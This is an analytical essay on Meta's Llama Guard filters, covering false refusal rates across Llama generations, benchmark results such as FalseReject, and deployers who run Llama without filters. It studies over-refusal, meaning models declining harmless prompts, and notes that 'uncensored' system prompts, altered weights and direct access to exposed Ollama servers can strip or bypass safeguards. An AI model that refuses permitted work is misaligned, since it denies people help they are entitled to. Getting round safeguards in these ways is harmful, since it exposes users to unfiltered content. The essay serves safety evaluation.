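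Meta reports that Llama 3 405B with Llama Guard was at least as safe as two unnamed commercial systems in every language it supports, and that its false refusal rate remained competitive. For Llama Guard 4, Meta says in the model card only that the model roughly matches or exceeds the older guards as an input and output filter, and gives no percentages for a full system.

### Why input filtering causes more refusals

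An input filter has to classify a request without seeing the chat model's answer. One of Meta's borderline prompts asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend who always acts like the main character. The word "steal" and the rivalry might lead an input filter to flag it. If the model suggests telling a good story at dinner, there is little reason for an output filter to flag the answer.

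Borderline prompts are especially hard for an input filter because they resemble harmful requests, but good answers to them usually don't resemble harmful answers. At the assumed starting rate, the model answers 900 of 1,000 borderline prompts. Of those 900, the input filter blocks 95 and the output filter blocks 25.

Input filtering also prevents users from getting the careful replies that a model can give to harmful requests. Meta's two rates do not measure this loss, because the prompt is harmful and the reply would not break the policy.

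Despite this, some deployers have good reasons to check inputs. Blocking a prompt early saves the computation needed to generate an answer. An output filter also has to wait for enough text to judge, so a product that streams its answers must either delay them or show unchecked text. Deployers can avoid the extra refusals by using the input filter's flag to guide the model's reply instead of blocking the prompt.

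### Choosing filters by category

Meta also broke down the English results by hazard category so that deployers could decide which categories to switch on. The table shows the share of violations that the filters removed in each category, starting with the lowest.

| Category | Removed by input filter | Removed by output filter | Removed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% |
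| Child Sexual Exploitation | 53% | 47% | 59% |
| Privacy | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 62% | 31% | 62% |
| Specialized Advice | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Violent Crimes | 67% | 53% | 80% |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| Hate | 36% | 82% | 91% |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Intellectual Property | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Defamation | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Sexual Content | 100% | 100% | 100% |
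| Elections | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3 may show a 0% reduction in weapons violations because the chat model, with strong training on this subject, refused every weapons prompt in the test and left no violations to filter. The result could also mean that the guard caught nothing. The 0% is therefore no reason to switch the category off, particularly for a deployer who uses a different or retrained chat model.

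For hate, the output filter did much better than the input filter. A request for a joke about the neighbours can look innocent, but the model's reply may be hateful. For self-harm, input filtering did better, removing 62% of violations compared with 31% for output filtering, and using both was no better than filtering inputs alone. This is a reason for a companion chatbot to check users' messages for signs of self-harm, preferably to guide the reply rather than to block it.

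The differences may come from very few answers. The three figures for hate, 36%, 82% and 91%, match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11 after rounding. The self-harm figures fit 8 and 4 out of 13, and those for child sexual exploitation fit 9, 8 and 10 out of 17. Larger numbers could produce the same percentages, so this is only an inference. If it is right, one more caught answer would move the result for hate by nine percentage points, and a slightly better score would be a weak reason for a deployer to choose one filter over another.

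However, both filters together removed only 59% of violations involving child sexual exploitation, the smallest reduction for any category except weapons. No legitimate product can accept the remaining 41%, so safety in this category depends heavily on the chat model itself refusing.

Meta breaks down the reduction in violations by category, but it reports the change in false refusals only for all categories together (95%, 25% or 102%, depending on the filter). The hypothetical hospital can see that switching off Specialized Advice gives up a 70% reduction in that kind of violation, but it would have to run its own test to find out how many of the nurses' legitimate questions the filter would otherwise have blocked.

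## How Llama's refusals loosened from Llama 2 to Llama 4

Llama Guard adds its own refusals to those of the chat model behind it. The chat models' own refusals have fallen since Llama 2, a well-documented decline that Meta credits to better training. Meta also began giving away guard models during those years, but the filters may not explain the decline, because some of the refusals that disappeared concerned subjects that Llama Guard does not check.

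### Llama 2 and harmless questions

When Meta (2024) released Llama 3, it acknowledged developers' complaints that Llama 2 sometimes refused innocuous prompts. Its example was "How do I kill a computer program?", which shares most of its words with "How do I kill my neighbor?" Meta attributed the mistake to over-generalisation. If nearly every training example that contains "kill" ends in a refusal, a model can do well in training by refusing any prompt that contains the word.

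XSTest, the public test set on which Meta later compared its guards, measures how often models refuse safe prompts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, count 250 safe prompts in it, all written by hand to resemble harmful ones. Any refusal of these prompts is an error, so a tester can measure excessive caution without first deciding what counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues consider XSTest, which dates from 2023, too simple for current models. The models they used to compare test sets refused 12.1% of its prompts on average.

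False refusals are a particular problem for an open-weight model because users can easily switch to a copy that somebody has altered. *llama we doing this again*, a post about Llama 2 on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the model's many false refusals would drive well-meaning users to alternatives. Someone who only wanted to stop a program, for example, might end up with a model that refuses nothing. The post argued that overly strict safety measures for open models "could actually decrease overall safety".

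Meta says in the Llama 3 model card that it improved its fine-tuning in response to developers' feedback, and that Llama 3 is "significantly less likely to falsely refuse" than Llama 2. It adds that refusing too much can be harmful in some contexts, but gives no figure for the improvement. Ollama, whose software runs language models on people's own computers, put Llama 3's false refusals at less than a third of Llama 2's in *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024). It illustrated the difference with small versions of both models and prompts such as "Can you help me kill time at the airport?", to which Llama 3 replied by suggesting shops and restaurants.

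Meta and Ollama both say that Llama's refusals fell, and many users at the time agreed, but the size of the drop is much less certain. A fall to one third could mean going from 30 refusals per 100 harmless prompts to 10, or from 3 to 1. Ollama also distributes Llama models, so it is hardly neutral.

### How Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse less

In July 2024, Meta's researchers described collecting hostile prompts for each type of harm and a matching set of borderline prompts. One hostile prompt asks how to hack voting machines to favour a candidate. A borderline counterpart might ask how officials check voting machines for tampering. With both in the training data, a model that refuses every mention of voting machines gets half the examples wrong, so it has to learn to use the rest of the sentence to decide whether to refuse.

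The model would learn to refuse by default if it saw too many hostile examples, and to comply if it saw too many borderline ones. The researchers used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas, and credited this with minimizing false refusals. They also found that the examples' quality mattered more than their number. Human-written data contained errors and inconsistencies, especially where the safety policy was subtle, so they built AI tools to help check it.

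The next stage was direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The model trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, and each step makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Meta included hostile and borderline prompts in these pairs. The pairs taught the model most when the two replies were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and testers compare two of them, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

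cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Orthogonal replies have a similarity of 0, while two refusals in slightly different words would have a similarity near 1. The model would learn little from a preference between those two refusals. It would learn more from a preference between a flat refusal and a full explanation of how officials test voting machines, because those replies are much less similar.

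Model size also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter model was worse than the 70-billion one at telling hostile prompts from borderline ones, and it needed a larger share of safety data to reach comparable safety. Capability could have had a similar effect across generations, because Llama 3 was far more capable than Llama 2. On MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, Meta reports 68.4 for the smallest Llama 3 instruct model, compared with 34.1 for the smallest Llama 2 and 52.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta also used seven times as much pre-training data for Llama 3, and believes the data's greater diversity helps the model recognise nuances.

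Meta also changed the tone of Llama 3's refusals, which may have made the model seem less restrictive without affecting how often it refused. The researchers wrote a guideline for tone, rewrote older training examples to fit it, and used a classifier to check the results. A user who gets "I can't help with that, but here is a hotline" instead of a lecture has still been refused. People who complained about Llama 2 often disliked both the refusals and the moralising, so impressions that a model is "less censored" are a poor substitute for counting its refusals.

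### Llama 4's tone and its answers on politics

Meta continued in the same direction with Llama 4. Meta says in the model card that it again trained on borderline and hostile prompts and tried to remove "preachy and overly moralizing language". It also made the model follow system prompts more closely, so that deployers can set the tone.

Meta's sample system prompt for Llama 4 instructs the model never to lecture people "to be nicer or more inclusive" and never to use phrases such as "it's important to". It also says the model need not be respectful when a user asks for something rude. The version in the model card tells the model not to refuse political and social prompts, while the version on Meta's documentation site mentions only political ones. Some of Llama 4's looseness therefore depends on text that a deployer can change or leave out.

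At the launch, Meta published three results on debated political and social topics.

| Measure | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused | 7% | Below 2% |
| Unequal refusals | Not given | Below 1% |
| Answers with a strong political lean | Twice Llama 4's rate | About the same rate as Grok |

Meta said it aimed to remove bias from Llama and make it able to explain both sides of contentious topics. It wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left on these topics because of the training data available on the internet.

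An unequal refusal presumably means that the model answers a request from one side of a dispute but declines the matching request from the other, for instance by writing an essay for gun control but not one against it. If so, part of this improvement follows from the lower refusal rate. When a model refuses a share *r* of all prompts in matched pairs, it can refuse exactly one prompt in at most a share 2*r* of the pairs. That maximum is 14% at a refusal rate of 7%, and 4% at a rate of 2%. Meta's figure is below 1%, which suggests that the remaining refusals were fairly even-handed, provided that Meta measured both rates on similar prompts.

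Meta does not say whether it ran these tests with its suggested system prompt, which would matter a lot because the prompt tells the model not to refuse political questions. The figures also cover only debated topics, so they don't measure how often Llama 4 declines a nurse's question about a toxic dose or how it handles requests that really are dangerous.

A model can also avoid political criticism while still answering the question, which a refusal rate would not capture. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested widely used models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. It found that some of them were significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression.

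### Over-refusal in outside tests

Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models, including five sizes of Llama 3, on FalseReject, a set of prompts that look harmful but are not. To create each prompt, one language model wrote a request that seemed dangerous, a second judged whether it was, and the first revised it in response. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model from a separate pool refused it and another model confirmed that it was harmless. For the 1,100 prompts in the test set, people also checked that a safe answer was possible in a suitable context.

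Claude 3.5 Sonnet then sorted the replies into refusals, full answers and partial answers, which help but avoid the risky part. The partial and outright-refusal columns below come from subtracting the published rates.

| Model | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5% | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 17.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.4% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
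| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.3% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

On this test, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, refused a quarter of the prompts outright, although Meta's researchers wrote that their models kept the false refusal rate low. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied less often than Llama 3.1 405B, with fewer than half of the prompts, so Llama was not unusually strict among the leading models of its time.

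These rates don't predict how often models refuse ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues discarded any prompt that no model refused, which built a high refusal rate into the set. In their comparison of test sets, models refused 40.5% of FalseReject prompts on average, but only 6.2% of those in OR-Bench, an earlier collection of 80,000 machine-written prompts. The test shows that plenty of false refusals remained in Llama 3, but it can't confirm or refute Meta's claim of progress between generations because it included neither Llama 2 nor Llama 4.

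The FalseReject results seem to conflict with Meta's finding about size, because the 1-billion-parameter Llama answered far more of the prompts than the 405-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of size within the Llama or Qwen families and concluded that capacity alone has little influence on over-refusal. But their comparison used only harmless prompts, while Meta looked at hostile and borderline prompts together. A small model may answer a suspicious-looking question because it doesn't detect the suspicious features, in which case it would also answer harmful questions. Meta also gave each size a different mix of safety data. The two findings are compatible if larger models separate the two kinds of prompt better but Meta tuned the largest one to be more cautious.

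A training experiment by the same researchers is more useful for explaining the change in Llama. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on about 12,000 general examples. In a second version, they added 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The target answers in those examples distinguish the safe reading of a question from the unsafe one and help with the safe one. The researchers repeated the comparison with general data that teaches step-by-step reasoning. Partial answers that avoid harm count as successes in every column.

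| Fine-tuning data | Harmful prompts handled safely (Sorry-Bench) | Harmless prompts answered (hard OR-Bench) | Harmless prompts answered (FalseReject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| General chat and FalseReject | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| General reasoning | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Reasoning and FalseReject | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

The model that trained only on reasoning data answered nearly every harmless prompt, but it answered most of the harmful ones too. With the FalseReject examples, the chat version answered 20 percentage points more of the hard OR-Bench prompts and became slightly safer as well. (Its near-perfect score on FalseReject is less impressive, since the training and test prompts came from the same process.)

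The researchers did this without a guard model. A modest number of well-chosen examples was enough to reduce false refusals with no measured loss of safety. Meta claims to have done the same with its borderline prompts on a much larger scale.

### Did the guard models make the difference?

The idea that filters explain why Llama refuses less could mean three things. The filters may have only accompanied the change, which Meta would have made anyway. Meta may have wanted a less restrictive model for other reasons but would have held back without a filter to recommend. Or having the filters may itself have been Meta's reason for reducing refusals.

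Llama Guard came out before Llama 3, which supports the weakest claim. Llama 4 fits less well, because it refused even less although Meta had no new guard ready at launch. Meta must also have settled Llama 3's training data well before the release, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which decision came first.

The system's design makes it plausible that the filters allowed Meta to loosen the model's refusals. Meta wrote in the Llama 3 card that its models are not meant to suit every developer's safety preferences "out-of-the-box". In the Llama 4 card, it calls system protections "key to achieving the right helpfulness-safety alignment", which is the closest it comes to saying that the filter affects how the model should balance helpfulness and safety. The earlier argument for dividing the work between model and filter also supports this explanation.

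When Meta tested Llama 4 for common uses such as chatbots, it paired the model with Llama Guard 3, which filtered both prompts and answers. A company that judges safety by the whole system can accept a model that gives a few more bad answers, as long as the filter catches them. Meta does not say that it did this, but if the model alone had become less safe, these tests would have partly hidden the change.

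Meta's tests of Llama 3 with and without Llama Guard showed that a filter can make up for some of the model's mistakes. But the tests compared the two set-ups at one point in time, so they don't show whether Meta had filters in mind when it trained the model.

Other results suggest that Llama 3 405B did not depend on Llama Guard for its caution. Tested without the guard, it was still more cautious than the rival open model, and on questions about long documents it had lower violation and false refusal rates than one of the commercial systems. Meta ran these tests itself, but it had no obvious reason to make the model look strict without the guard.

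The kinds of refusal that Meta removed are better evidence of whether Llama Guard compensated for the looser models. Explaining how to kill a computer program is safe without a filter, and so is answering most debated political questions. An essay against gun control breaks none of Llama Guard's rules unless it defames someone, attacks a group or misleads people about an election. If Llama Guard would pass an answer anyway, it adds no protection that could justify removing the refusal. The filter could only have compensated for looser limits on the harms it covers, such as medical advice or erotica, and Meta does not report how refusals changed in those categories.

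Meta also used trained refusals alongside the filter in its own assistant, Meta AI. In an example Meta describes, someone asks the assistant how to steal money from a boss. A classifier detects the prompt, and the model replies, as it was trained to, that it can't give guidance on breaking the law.

Other laboratories offer a rough comparison. Mistral 7B refused almost nothing outright on FalseReject, more than a year before Mistral released its guard model Shieldstral. OpenAI had offered a moderation service since before Llama Guard existed, yet GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than half of the FalseReject prompts. So a company doesn't need its own guard model to release a permissive model, and it may still release a cautious one when it has a moderation filter. A proper test would track each laboratory's refusals over time, because Mistral may never have trained its model to refuse much.

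### Other reasons Meta had to loosen the model

Developers' complaints are the best documented motive for loosening refusals, because Meta cites them in both the Llama 3 model card and the accompanying post. They also explain the timing, since they followed Llama 2's release and the next generation, Llama 3, was Meta's first chance to respond.

Competition probably added to the pressure. A developer who found Llama 2 too restrictive could easily switch to another open model, whereas a large customer of a hosted service may have contracts and software to move. Meta does not say that it feared losing developers to Mistral or anyone else. By 2025, however, it was openly comparing Llama's political answers with Grok's, and Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) said both were presented as models that answer questions others refuse.

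Axios also reported a political explanation from Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called Meta's focus on left-leaning bias "a pretty blatant ideological play" to win over the Trump administration. Researchers and human rights groups worried that Meta was steering Llama to the right. The timing fits Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, a few months after Trump returned to office, but Meta had already reduced refusals in Llama 3 a year earlier. Hanna was interpreting Meta's conduct from outside the company, and Meta's own explanation, that it wanted balanced answers, could also be true.

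These motives are compatible with the claim that filters permitted the change, since a company can respond to complaints and also feel safer doing so because it has a filter to offer. But they weaken the claim that filters caused the change, because Meta had enough reasons to reduce refusals without filters. The evidence shows that the filters accompanied the loosening and makes it plausible that they permitted some of it, but it does not show that they caused it.

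The Llama 4 card gives neither a violation rate nor a false refusal rate, for the model alone or for the full system. Meta could settle much of the question of why refusals loosened by publishing both rates for the bare Llama 2, 3 and 4 models on the same prompts, broken down by hazard category. If Meta came to rely on filters to block requests that the model used to refuse, the bare model's violation rate should have risen in the categories that Llama Guard covers. If Meta's training improved instead, false refusals should have fallen without that rise.

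### How filters can cancel the improvement

Filters could give a developer a reason to loosen the model. Llama Guard adds false refusals, so if Meta expected deployers to use it and wanted the finished product to refuse no more than before, the model itself would have to refuse less. Nothing Meta has published shows that it reasoned this way.

Let *r* be the model's own false refusal rate, and *g* the share of the remaining borderline prompts on which the filter blocks the exchange by mistake. The whole system's false refusal rate is then:

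*r* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

However permissive the model becomes, the system's false refusal rate cannot fall below *g*, the rate at which the filters wrongly block prompts the model would have answered. Full filtering roughly doubled false refusals in Meta's English test of Llama 3 405B. If the model alone had refused 10% of borderline prompts, *g* would be about 11%.

Suppose an older, stricter model refuses 15% of borderline prompts and runs without a filter, while its successor refuses only 5%. With Llama Guard on both inputs and outputs, and the same *g*, the newer system refuses 15.8%, slightly more than the old model did. With output filtering only, *g* would be about 3% and the system would refuse 7.6%, which preserves most of the reduction in refusals.

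## What happens when deployers leave the filters out

A deployer who runs the chat model without Llama Guard keeps the full reduction in refusals. Leaving the guard out takes no effort because it is a separate download. Adding Llama Guard 4 from Hugging Face means finding its page, accepting a licence, giving Meta a full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and then connecting the guard to the chat model. How much protection users lose depends on why the guard is missing.

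### Four reasons for running Llama without Llama Guard

Some deployers use another company's filter. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives a single command that downloads the guard model and runs it through Ollama, which can also run Llama. A company that uses this model with Llama may protect its users as well as it would with Llama Guard, but it would still appear unprotected in a survey that covered only Llama Guard.

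Other deployers have never heard of Llama Guard. A student might install Llama on a home computer, turn it into a homework helper for her younger brother and his friends, and never open the model card. She might well add a filter if the installer offered one.

Cost and speed put off some deployers who do know about the filter. *Configure Safety Shields*, a fips-agents tutorial on building AI agents, specifies a second graphics processor with at least 48 gigabytes of memory for Llama Guard. The AI company Aleph Alpha estimates in its customer documentation, *Guardrails*, that each check with Llama Guard 3 takes between half a second and two seconds. At that speed, checking the prompt and then the answer adds one to four seconds to users' wait.

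Memory is a bigger obstacle for people with small machines. Llama Guard 3 8B is as large as the 8-billion-parameter chat model it might protect, so adding it roughly doubles the memory the system needs. It adds only about 2% to a system built on the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta's 438-megabyte guard for phones would suit a home computer better, but the owner may not know it exists.

Paying a host to run Llama Guard costs less than buying the hardware for it. Cloudflare, which runs models on its own servers for customers, lists Llama Guard 3 8B at $0.48 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million output tokens. Almost all of the cost is for input, because the model's verdict is only a few tokens long. If each check takes 1,000 input tokens, checking both sides of a million exchanges costs about $960. A business could easily afford that, but someone who runs the chat model at home for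 free may not want to pay anything.

Finally, some people leave the filter out because they want the answers it blocks. A fraudster might want scam letters, but there are honest reasons too. The developer news site daily.dev summarises a Red Hat post about a system that handles workplace IT requests. Its developers kept Llama Guard 3 8B but switched off four categories (Privacy, Specialized Advice, Code Interpreter Abuse and Self-Harm) because the guard flagged legitimate tasks such as looking up an employee.

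A company that uses another vendor's filter still has two layers of protection. If a student, a company trying to save money or a fraudster runs the model without any filter, the only protections are the model's own refusals and any system prompt they write. The fraudster may also try to remove the refusals.

### What leaving out the filters does to violations

Meta measured how much Llama Guard 3 improved the safety of Llama 3 405B, and the same figures give an estimate of the damage from leaving it out. If filters remove a share *d* of violations, a share 1 − *d* remains. The unfiltered model therefore produces this many times as many violations as the filtered system:

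1 / (1 − *d*)

Filtering both prompts and answers cut violations in English by 86%, so a deployer who uses no filters gets about seven times as many violations as one who uses both. Filtering only answers cut them by 75%, so a deployer with no filters gets four times as many as one who filters only answers.

False refusals, by contrast, fall when the filters are left out. Full filtering raised them by 102%, so removing it cuts them by about half. An output filter raised them by 25%, so leaving it out reduces them by only a fifth.

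The same calculation gives smaller multiples for the seven other languages in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| Language | Violations removed by full filtering | Violations without it, as a multiple | Fall in false refusals without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 7.1 | 50% |
| German | 77% | 4.3 | 27% |
| Hindi | 71% | 3.4 | 38% |
| Portuguese | 65% | 2.9 | 28% |
| Spanish | 60% | 2.5 | 21% |
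| French | 59% | 2.4 | 22% |
| Thai | 51% | 2.0 | 28% |
| Italian | 48% | 1.9 | 22% |

The multiple is highest in English because the filter works best there. Leaving it out makes less difference in Italian, but only because the filtered Italian system already lets more unsafe content through.

Applying the calculation to single categories gives a rough estimate of how the Red Hat developers' choice would affect violations. Switching the categories off would mean about 2.6 times as many self-harm violations, 2.5 times as many privacy violations and 3.3 times as many involving specialized advice. These estimates are based on very few answers, and a tool that resets passwords may rarely receive prompts on these subjects.

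A second test by Meta gives a much smaller multiple for requests for help with cyberattacks. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the company's paper on the third version of its security tests, full filtering with Llama Guard 3 cut violations by 50.4% for the 405B model and 53.9% for the 70B model, so leaving it out roughly doubles them. Cyberattacks belong to the Non-Violent Crimes category, where the same guard removed every violation in Meta's general test. The multiple for that category can't be calculated from the general test because the formula would divide by zero.

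In the security test, the model refused almost none of the borderline requests without Llama Guard, 2% with an output filter, and 10% with both input and output filters. A deployer who left out both filters would therefore avoid nearly all false refusals here, not just half.

### Limits of the estimate

Meta does not give the starting rate, so seven times as many violations could still be very few. If the unfiltered model breaks the policy on 10% of hostile prompts, leaving out the filters lets through about 86 more bad answers per 1,000 prompts. If it does so on 0.5%, leaving them out lets through about four more.

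The formula also magnifies small errors. A filter that removes 80% of violations gives a multiple of 5, and one that removes 90% gives a multiple of 10. A modest change in the test prompts could therefore change the English figure of seven substantially.

Meta's figures assume one attempt per prompt, but someone who wants a harmful answer can try again. Suppose each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success without filters and a 1.4% chance with them. After 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65% without filters and 13% with them, so leaving the filters out makes success about five times as likely, down from seven times for a single attempt. After 50 attempts, the chances are over 99% and 51%. Filters reduce the risk by a larger proportion for people who ask once, such as a child who stumbles onto a bad subject, than for a user who keeps rewording the request.

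The general results also come from a single large model. The two model sizes in the security test gave similar multiples, which is mildly reassuring, but neither is small enough to run on an ordinary home computer. Meta has not published the percentages needed to repeat the calculation for Llama 4 with Llama Guard 4. Meta's figures also do not apply to retrained models, because retraining can change how often a model gives bad answers and how many of them Llama Guard detects.

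### Whether the software filters by default

Llama Stack, a framework for building AI applications, began as a project around Meta's models. Its filters are called shields. According to Llama Stack's *Safety Guardrails*, a developer registers a shield and then names it in the agent's settings, under input shields, output shields or both. If the developer leaves both settings empty, the agent runs without a filter.

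Llama Stack used to record a safety check that found no violation even when an agent had no shields. A deployer reading these records could have believed that Llama Guard was approving every message. In Llama Stack's *[bugfix] no shield_call when there's no shields configured*, a developer pointed out that nobody could tell these records from those of real checks with clean results, and removed the empty step.

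In 2026, the maintainers renamed the project OGX and stressed that it works with 23 providers and is not only for Llama. Their announcement includes a sample request in which Llama 3.3 70B searches a company's documents and uses an outside tool. The request names no filter. According to fips-agents, OGX runs a shield when the agent names it in the request. So a company could set up Llama Guard correctly on its server and still send unfiltered requests from one part of its product because a programmer forgot one line.

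RHPDS's *Adding Guardrails*, a Red Hat workshop exercise, also starts with the Llama model already running. Participants then add Llama Guard 3 1B by editing a configuration file.

Samples and exercises leave out much of what a finished product needs, so they are weak evidence of what companies do. But they all establish the same default, in which a working chatbot comes first and the filter is an extra step that a developer in a hurry can postpone indefinitely.

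### What hosting services include

Many deployers use a copy of Llama run by a cloud company instead of downloading the model themselves. Several of these companies also leave it to the customer to add the filter. Cloudflare sells Llama Guard as a separate model, and Nvidia lists Llama Guard 4 separately in its catalogue. When Together AI began offering Llama Guard, customers could apply it to any of more than 100 open models by adding one parameter to a request, but customers who didn't know about the parameter got unfiltered answers.

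Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, updated in May 2026, describes request and response filters as a beta feature that customers configure themselves. Google Cloud's managed Llama 4 Scout runs without Llama Guard, so a customer who moved to it from one of Google Cloud's earlier managed Llama models could have lost a filter without deciding to.

Aleph Alpha, by contrast, screens every request before it reaches the language model, with Llama Guard 3 among the built-in checks. For each category, the operator can block requests, allow them with a notice, or allow them without one. A default filter is therefore commercially possible, at least for business customers who will accept the delay it adds.

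### How often deployers leave the filters out

There is no good measure of how many Llama deployments run without a filter. The best available evidence comes from an internet scan and download counts, which measure other things. A useful survey of developers would have to ask about any filter, not only Llama Guard, and count each deployment's users.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by researchers at the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly accessible computers running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. Llama was the most common model family however the researchers counted. About 36% of the machines appeared only once, while a core of roughly 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, so a stranger might be able to make them run code or contact other systems as well as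 write text.

At least 201 machines, about one in 870, used a standard "uncensored" system prompt with instructions to drop the model's safety limits. SentinelLABS call this a lower bound because they could read system prompts only on machines that exposed them. According to *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters report on the scan reproduced by LexisNexis, prompts were visible for about a quarter of the models, and the researchers judged that 7.5% of these could enable harm. So fewer than 2% of all the models observed had a visible prompt that they judged could enable harm. Open declarations of bad intent seem to be rare, but someone who wants a model without limits can also download altered weights and leave the system prompt blank.

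The researchers did not measure how many of these machines had a guard model. Doing so from outside would be difficult, because a filter often runs in the application between the user and Ollama. A filter in the application also does not protect a server that is exposed directly. If a clinic puts Llama Guard in its chatbot's website but leaves the Ollama server behind it open to the internet, patients who use the website get filtered answers, but a stranger who connects directly to the server bypasses the filter.

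These machines are also a poor sample of Llama deployments, because the scan would miss a company's properly secured server but include a forgotten test machine. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of machines, so Meta's results for a 405-billion-parameter model are a particularly rough guide here.

Download counts don't show what share of deployers use a filter either. Hugging Face recorded 154,991 downloads of Meta's Llama Guard 4 in a single month in mid-2026, so there is clearly some demand for it. Dividing that figure by the downloads of Llama's instruct models would not give the share, because downloads don't correspond to deployers. An automated test may download the same model hundreds of times, while a large company can serve millions of people from one copy. The count also leaves out people who get Llama through Ollama's own library or use it on a cloud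 service, and those who use an older Llama Guard or another company's filter.

The evidence on defaults is therefore more informative than any of these counts. Leaving the filter out requires no decision, so it is probably common among small deployers, but nobody can reliably estimate how common.

### Can a removable safeguard protect anyone?

Critics of Meta argue that a safeguard anyone can remove restrains only well-meaning people. Transformer made the general case in *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* in late 2024, after Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools. Meta had replied that any such use was unauthorised. Transformer answered that Meta's usage policy, like its other "so-called 'safeguards'", "has no teeth" because the company releases its weights openly. The argument also applies to filters, since a fraudster who runs his own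 copy of Llama will not install Llama Guard.

Meta's response to the 2026 scan did not address this objection. When Reuters asked what developers should do about the abuse of open models, a spokesperson declined to answer but pointed to the company's protection tools and *Responsible Use Guide* (Carrier Management, 2026). These help owners who want to make their systems safer, but Reuters was asking about criminals and careless owners, who are unlikely to use them.

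But the critics' argument doesn't distinguish the deployer, who can delete a filter, from the user, who usually cannot. A fraudster who wants a bank's chatbot to write a scam letter has to get past the bank's filter, so a filter that only well-meaning deployers install still protects against ill-meaning users. Meta tested this situation with its hostile prompts. The critics are right about people who run their own copies of the model, but wrong if they mean that the filter is useless everywhere.

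Defenders of Meta's approach can reply that people can also remove the refusals trained into open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. If a determined person can remove either kind of safeguard, Meta gives up little by putting a limit in a filter instead of the model.

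That works for the fraudster but not for the student with the homework helper. The model's refusals stay unless somebody deliberately removes them, whereas a filter is absent until somebody adds it. The student does neither, so she and her brother keep the protection of the refusals without knowing about it, but they have no filter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 deployers, 5 would remove any safeguard, 55 use a filter, and 40 never added one because they had not heard of it or wanted to save money. A limit that Meta trains into the model holds for 95 of them, while a limit that exists only in the filter holds for 55. The defenders' reply is about the 5 who would remove either safeguard, but the two designs differ only for the 40 who never added a filter, and nobody has measured how large that group really is.

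Counting deployers may exaggerate how much protection is lost, because one company with a filter and ten million customers matters more than thousands of home computers with few users. The unfiltered share of users could be small. Leaving out the filter also removes a limit only if Meta has moved that limit out of the model, and there is no proof that it moved any. If the model still refuses to help with a scam, a student who runs it without a filter loses only the second layer of protection. In return, she gets fewer false refusals, which she may well prefer.

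The type of harm also matters. One malicious deployer with instructions for making nerve gas is enough to cause a disaster, even if most deployers are careful. A filter won't stop him, and a trained refusal may only slow him down. For everyday harms, such as a cruel reply to a teenager who mentions cutting herself, the likely victims are users of ordinary products whose makers never thought about filters. Refusals and careful answers trained into the model still reach those users when deployers leave out Llama Guard, which is a strong reason for Meta to keep such behaviour in the model even if it also provides a filter.

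Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, argued in the Reuters report that laboratories are not responsible for every misuse of an open model but must "anticipate foreseeable harms" and provide tools and guidance. Meta has provided plenty of both, but it can also foresee that many people will run Llama without the tools, so it should anticipate the unfiltered model's behaviour too. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, said the company's checks before a release include the risks of "internet-exposed, self-hosted" use. Meta tested Llama 4 for common uses with Llama Guard switched on, so the results apply to a safer system than the student's.

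### What a different default would change

If filtering were on by default, the student would have a filter without needing to know about it. A company that wanted to save money would have to decide to switch it off. It would delay the fraudster by only a few seconds. Defaults mainly help people who don't think about filtering, and the present arrangement leaves those people without a filter.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. The scan found 175,108 open machines. Some deployers will change a default that is this easy to reverse, though nobody knows how many more machines would have been exposed if Ollama were open from the start.

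Full filtering by default could also do harm, because it adds so many false refusals that irritated owners might switch off the whole system. Filtering only outputs would be a better default. Using a small guard would also save home users from running a second large model. Meta would need to test a small guard with output-only filtering first, because its published results come from the 8-billion-parameter guard.

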